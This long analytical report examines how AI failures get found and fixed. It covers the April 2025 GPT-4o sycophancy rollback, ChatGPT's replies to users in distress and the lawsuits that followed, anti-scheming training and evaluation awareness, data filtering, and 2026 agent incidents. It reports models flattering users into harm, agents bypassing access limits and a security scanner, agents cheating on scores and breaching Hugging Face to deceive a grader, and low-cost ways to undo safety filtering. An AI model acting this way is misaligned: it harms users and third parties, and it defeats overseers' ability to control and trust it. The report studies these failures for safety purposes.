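### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It gave no advance notice because it expected users to find the change subtle. Over the weekend, staff monitored usage and feedback while users complained about the model's behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one of the more disturbing examples, reported by *Bloomberg*, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the fault a big story and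 said that several journalists had contacted him about it (Willison, 2025).

By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came three days after the release began, and the restoration was complete after about five days, close to the four-day repair in the earlier example.

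OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old model and could remove the fault without first understanding it. Waymo could not do this with school buses, because it had to get its cars to do something they had not been doing reliably.

The complaints exposed a fault that another kind of user feedback had helped cause and had helped conceal during A/B testing. A rating records only a click, but a complaint can include the reply and explain what is wrong with it, and other users can check whether they get similar replies.

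The update affected many people even though OpenAI corrected it quickly. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the update reached general release in two days. The company did not publish how often the new version flattered users or encouraged something dangerous, so the number of people it harmed is unknown. If it gave dangerous encouragement to only one in 100,000 weekly users, that would be 5,000 people.

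Most of the changes OpenAI then promised apply before release. It said that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The company's doctrine of iterative deployment is supposed to work this way, and in this case a failure in use led to more restrictions before release.

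### Replies to people in mental distress

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which also had problems. In May 2025, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discussed a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and noted that the update had made an existing pattern much worse. Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* then wrote about users whose conversations with the chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy that July.

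On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, by then a version of GPT-5, to improve its responses to people in distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users in distress and how much the replies had improved. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users, a figure that can be used to convert the shares into numbers of people.

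| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fall in poor replies in live use | Fall in poor replies on hard cases, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 42% |

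Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are severely ill or suicidal.

The estimates depend on OpenAI's system for detecting such conversations, and the company warns that it must accept some false positives to find enough real cases. Suppose 0.04% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system detects 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,500 other users, it will flag about 0.07% of all users, and more than half of those flags will be mistakes. OpenAI does not give the actual error rates and says its estimates may change significantly.

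The measurements of the improvement also come from OpenAI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, analysing or rating replies, or advising on the approach. A reply counts as "poor" if it does not fully follow OpenAI's rules for such conversations. The live-use figures for psychosis and mania compare the October model with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

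The automated tests show the most impressive improvement, but they exaggerate it because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August model to 93% for the October one on the mental-health test, and from 51% to 98% on the emotional-reliance test. For example, two equally good models might each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 80%.

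According to the same document, neither test existed when OpenAI released the August model, more than three months after the company had promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI did have older tests for self-harm, on which the August model scored 87% for users expressing intent and 81% for requests for instructions. The October model scored 93% and 89%.

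These figures don't measure what happened to users. A reply can follow OpenAI's rules and still fail to help someone. The company also reported the fall in poor replies but not how common they had been in live use. If 10% of the 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning had been getting poor replies, a 65% reduction would still leave 42,000 getting them.

### The lawsuits

Families were suing chatbot companies before OpenAI's April update. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or real people. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after forming a deep attachment to the company's bots. She alleged that Character.AI had too few safeguards and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

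In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not immediately available. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

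The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's response to the lawsuit, in which the company said he had broken its terms of use and had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

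Early in 2026, a California judge coordinated a group of similar cases in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court motion discussed eight of the cases, five of which involved deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so restrictions for children would not have covered them.

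By December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which would require them to prove that it was defective but not that OpenAI was careless.

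Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse OpenAI of claiming without good reason that its products were safe, and of releasing one model after another with too little testing. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update suggests that it did not want flattery that extreme, but is little evidence of whether it wanted milder forms that users might like.

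Some of the alleged failures happened after the October 2025 improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and agreed to help when Mathias asked to schedule posts to appear after he died. If a court confirms this, it will show that the improved model could still fail badly, even if it failed less often, as OpenAI claims. Other companies face similar claims. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

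The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because it also depends on publicity and on how many lawyers take such cases. Population statistics are not much help either. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths, which researchers would struggle to detect because many other things affect suicide rates.

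### What made the companies act

User complaints and press attention were enough to make OpenAI withdraw the flattering update, and it did so before a court or regulator could have done much.

The reasons for the October improvements are less clear. The press was reporting on delusions by May. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it said it was already working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. Raine's parents did not sue until 26 August, so their lawsuit cannot have started that work, though it may have sped it up. Thubron attributes other changes to the lawsuit, including a rule against discussing suicide with users under 18, but adds that OpenAI relaxed some of its mental-health restrictions a month later. The company also introduced parental controls.

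Legislation mostly came afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that the lawsuits led to more scrutiny from lawmakers, including in California, which passed laws in 2025 to make chatbots safer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, on companion chatbots, ten days after OpenAI's October update, so the law did not force that update, although OpenAI could see that legislation was likely.

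Character.AI's largest change followed a similar path. In autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, the company said it would bar users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its bots. By then it faced many lawsuits as well as criticism from parents and safety groups, so it is hard to say how much the courts contributed. If Garcia's allegations are right, the same kind of failure remained possible for more than a year and a half after her son's death.

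### Why one failure took longer to fix

The five conditions for feedback to work explain much of the difference in speed.

| Condition | Flattering update | Replies to people in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users shared examples within days | Conversations are private, and the user may not see a problem |
| Attributable | The change began with one release | Illness, family life and many other causes are involved |
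| Reversible | OpenAI could restore the old model | OpenAI can change the model, but a death is permanent |
| Small at first | No; general release took two days | Rare for each user, but spread across hundreds of millions |
| Reason to fix it | Users complained and the press noticed | Some users want the behaviour; legal pressure came later |

Releasing the update to fewer people at first would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI had already given it to a small group in the A/B test, but missed the flattery because it looked mainly at ratings and usage. A longer trial in which staff read what users wrote might have revealed the problem while few people had the new model.

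Users can also resist a fix. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained that they missed the older model's personality. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users probably had good reasons to prefer it, but people who depend emotionally on a chatbot are also likely to object when its maker changes it. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups suing OpenAI, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o.

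OpenAI can see signs of distress that the public can't. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, according to Orlins, in *Objection*. If so, OpenAI's systems detected the danger in time, but nobody acted effectively on the warnings. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week would take trained staff 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time workers. Reviewing only the most confident warnings would take fewer people but would miss more users in danger.

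## Training safety into a model before release: two experiments

OpenAI accidentally trained ChatGPT to flatter people by rewarding the wrong answers. Developers also deliberately train models to be safer, and the case for restriction before release depends partly on how well this works. Of two experiments from 2025, one tried to change how a model behaves by teaching it rules against deception, and the other tried to limit what a model knows by keeping dangerous biology out of its training data.

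### Rules against covert action

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to scheme. A scheming model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Hidden goals are hard to measure, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it or deliberately doing badly on a test.

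The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their method, deliberative alignment, starts from a short list of principles, including a rule against covert action and strategic deception. The model first works through tasks with the principles in its prompt and reasons about how they apply. The researchers then train it to produce the same kind of reasoning without the principles in its prompt. In a second stage, another model that can read the principles scores the answers, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that follow them.

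The test set had 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations, chosen to be very different from the training tasks. The reported rate of covert action fell from about 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both are roughly 30-fold reductions. In the harm formula, a reduction of that size has the same effect as shortening a repair from 30 days to one, provided the improvement also holds in real use.

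The researchers designed the situations to tempt the models, so the rates do not predict how often covert action would happen in ordinary work. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million such situations. OpenAI has not released the weights of either model, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly, and no one seems to have replicated the experiment independently.

### When a model recognises the test

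The models often noted in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test of their alignment. To find out whether this evaluation awareness affected the results, the researchers varied how much of it appeared in the reasoning. Covert action became less common when they increased it and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that evaluation awareness caused part of the improvement.

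Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and o3 recognised none of the tests before the new training. For recognition alone to explain the fall in covert action from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise 97% of the tests. If it recognised 80%, it would have acted covertly in 2% of the rest. The training would then have made covert action 6.5 times rarer, a useful reduction but much smaller than the headline result.

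A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers cannot measure recognition just by counting mentions. Forkast reports that Apollo found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many but mentioned them less. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports the second possibility. In nearly every open model it examined, the model's internal activity distinguished tests from real use better than its answers did.

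In the same study, researchers altered that internal signal in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This changed the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards by 7.5 percentage points, while random alterations had no such effect. The model seems to have become safer when pushed towards treating a situation as real use, the opposite of the pattern in o3 and o4-mini. Evaluation awareness can therefore change behaviour, but perhaps not in the same direction in every model.

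Some mentions of testing are also harmless. For example, a model may remark that a user could be checking whether it can keep to a word limit. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that the total number of remarks about testing can change while the number relevant to safety stays the same.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that models in these tests may be responding to cues about what the researchers expect, without any hidden goal. If so, the original 13% is as hard to interpret as the later 0.4%, since some of the misbehaviour could also be a performance. The study does not rule out scheming.

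These doubts matter in practice because companies rely on evaluations to decide whether to release a model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview, notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work this way. It recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators better access, and strengthening safeguards after release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

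### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Even if training can remove a failure, someone has to find a method that works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and following instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

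For each failure, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method achieves 80%, 80% and 5% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. A method that achieves no improvement on one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly weakened a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

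The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top-ranked method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and human researchers 20%. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

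In a separate trial, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% that the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had spent 60 hours trying to raise the model's score on this audit, so the model may do worse on other audits.

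The unseen benchmarks tested the same ten failures in different ways, so none of these tests measured failures that nobody had listed. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise even to these. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also warn that reducing one failure can worsen another, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

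Developers can learn from real failures which tests are missing. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found when investigating cybersecurity incidents, and that it had since added tests for those behaviours. This supports the weak claim about feedback. Somebody has to discover a failure first, but once there is a good test for it, automated researchers may be able to reduce it before the next release.

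Another difficulty is that some alignment research, such as arguing that a new model is safe overall, has no clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors, even if none of them were trying to sabotage it. If neither people nor other agents noticed the errors, a developer could release a dangerous model with unjustified confidence. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing failures they could measure.

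### Filtering dangerous biology from training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous information. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned from unfiltered text, and others from text with material related to biological threats removed.

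The filter had to use little computing power because the training data contained so many documents. A program first searched them for terms associated with biological threats and flagged any document with at least two. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the flagged documents and keep those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every flagged document. A weaker version used the review in the final training phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

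O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions on harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their standard question set was easy to exploit: always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options together. In that format, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

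The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on relevant scientific text. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Circuit breaking, a leading alternative, disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

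Retraining also makes evaluation awareness less of a concern. If the knowledge had still been in the model but withheld during testing, retraining should have restored it quickly, as it does in models with the earlier defences.

Filtering seems better suited to removing knowledge than to changing behaviour. In earlier experiments, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, while specialised scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering cannot replace training against covert action, because a model does not need rare facts to deceive someone.

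The protection also fails when someone supplies the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt.

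This matters most for models that can search the web or read documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information with a search tool could also find it without the model, so the model may add little. But the model could still help that person interpret or combine what they find, and the paper's question-and-answer test did not measure this.

### Later tests of filtering

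Several teams tested filtering again in 2026, using other data and models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing only the medical words and phrases in documents did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

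Filtering also worked better on larger models. With words and phrases filtered out, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same level on medical text as it would have with unfiltered data. Filtering whole documents increased the computing needed only about 30 times.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports less lasting protection in models that learn patterns in proteins. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data weakened the models' predictions about viruses while largely preserving their performance on other proteins, and this effect again grew with model size. But retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance, and for the largest model, with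 3 billion parameters, the computing cost less than $80.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much retraining. They thought the data might be the real obstacle, because the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. The cost of an attack therefore depends heavily on what data already exists. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so filtering gives the protein models little protection against someone with the skill to retrain them.

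Another approach makes the missing knowledge harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. A model of about 1 billion parameters trained with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical text. With the added steps, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. General performance changed little, though the model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

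| Study | Material removed | Largest model | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | 1.8 billion | About 10 times that of a leading method for removing knowledge after training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Less than $80 of computing to restore performance |
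| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical text | 1 billion | 100,000 tokens with filtering alone; 2.09 million with added steps |

The range from 100,000 to 300 million tokens partly reflects different measures of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions correctly. A model may learn a subject's vocabulary and style well before it learns the facts. The studies also differ in subject, model size and filter, so the figures do not show which method is strongest. All found that filtering selectively weakens the chosen ability. Rathi and Radford and Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models lose more of it, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, filtering alone weakened medical knowledge by about the same amount at every model size. None of the models tested was nearly as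 capable as the leading ones.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats filtering training data as one of the most durable defences available, but not a sufficient one. It adds that researchers still do not know which training content produces which abilities. A filter can therefore miss something important, as a safety test can.

### Models that nobody can recall

These limits matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can check requests and answers, change the model, suspend a user's account or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off external safeguards such as content filters, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, and can retrain the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who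 want the dangerous one will keep their copies.

For those copies, the number of days until repair in the harm formula then has no upper limit. In the earlier example, a fault caused 100 cases a day, and a repair after four days limited the total to 400. If 1% of use continues on the old version at the same failure rate, it will cause one case a day, or another 400 in a little over a year. Deliberate misuse makes this worse, because the people who refuse the correction are the ones most likely to cause harm.

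Safety work before release therefore has to do much more for an open-weight model. Filtering suits this purpose because its effect is part of the weights that people download. Refusal training also changes the weights, but a short period of retraining can undo it. Even filtering only makes an attack harder, and once someone has restored the dangerous ability, they can share the altered model with people who lack the skill or data to restore it themselves.

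Closed models can benefit from filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without sensitive knowledge and let trusted researchers connect the model to a database of that knowledge. The company could then choose who gets access, because the model can use information in its prompt, an ability that is a weakness in an open-weight model.

### How long one developer's restraint lasts

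A developer that withholds or filters its own model cannot control what other developers release. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

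The lag may be longer for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that public ones may understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. However, some private tests run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

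If one company withholds a closed model because of a dangerous ability, an open-weight model with similar general ability may therefore appear within four to eight months. The delay can still be valuable because software companies, for example, could use it to fix weaknesses that the withheld model had found. But one company's restraint only postpones the risk unless open-weight developers also take precautions.

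Epoch's index measures general ability, so an open-weight model could score as high as a closed one and still lack dangerous biological knowledge if its developer had filtered the training data. Some leading developers had mentioned such filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering by some open-weight developers would achieve little if others released equally capable unfiltered models, since anyone looking for the missing knowledge could download those instead.

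The lag could let open-weight developers learn from failures in closed models already in use. They would have to act on those lessons early, because a filter works only if it is in place before the main training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A developer that discovers a danger after training may have to train a new model from scratch, and four months' warning may not be enough for that.

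## AI agents in 2026: failures before public release

Filtering and alignment training happen before anyone uses a model. Its first users are usually the developer's own staff and testers, and several of the best-documented failures of AI agents in 2026 happened at that stage. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of these models were not available to the public, and others were running without their usual safeguards. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the harm, and there were no customers to report it.

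### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a single problem for very long periods without help. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached an access limit, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

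In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

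In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model bypassed it and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard may approve each action in a sequence and still miss their combined effect.

OpenAI's existing tests had not detected these behaviours, so it paused access and changed the system. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions, and the model then stayed within its limits for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole session as it develops and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

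OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into tests, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in later use, though it gave no figures. These tests cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. Under a statistical estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind roughly equals the share of recorded failures that are the only one of their kind. If 10 of 50 recorded failures are unique, the next one has about a one-in-five chance of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same, so the chance could well be higher for a more capable model.

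Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of these misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI did not publish the number of situations or the share of misbehaviour caught. Even if the replay included 30 serious actions and the monitor caught them all, it could still miss up to 10% of such actions in future (by the 3/*n* rule, with 95% confidence). The check was also weaker because the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour.

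OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. It sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, because limited use revealed what its tests had missed. The episode is good evidence for the weak claim about feedback, but the feedback came from use inside the company, and OpenAI restricted the model before giving more people access. OpenAI also calls pre-deployment evaluations essential. All the evidence comes from OpenAI, and no outside organisation is known to have checked it.

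### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies for customers and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards.

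The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. They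 had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and replace stolen credentials, although it had no part in OpenAI's test.

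The agents were learning from one another, so one agent's failure made others more likely. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a way onto the internet by itself, 20,000 isolated agents would produce two failures on average. But if agents can share what they find, those two discoveries may be enough for hundreds of others to get online. Testing agents one at a time would give little warning of this spread.

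### Nine days to identify the source

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

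On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents inside its own systems. That activity was not part of the attack, but investigating it led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Identifying the source took nine days from the agents' first access to Hugging Face's production data, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face had been less able to detect an intrusion or less willing to announce one.

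Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

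The repair came quickly, within two days, but it only closed particular routes and left the agents' behaviour unchanged. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. Waymo's first repair for its school-bus failures was also fast and incomplete.

The slow response may also have made the failure more likely. In the harm formula, a delay like this can raise *p* as well as the number of days. OpenAI trained the research model during a period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and training sometimes rewarded agents for using systems outside their task. In one training run, the model probed surrounding systems more often over time. OpenAI discovered this trend when it reviewed its records after the attack. An earlier review could have revealed the problem before the agents harmed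 another company.

Impossible tasks, persistent agents and contact between agents had already occurred together in May, on a smaller scale. This makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the attack as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

Afterwards, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and a day's warning would have helped only if staff had stopped the test, which they did not do in June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

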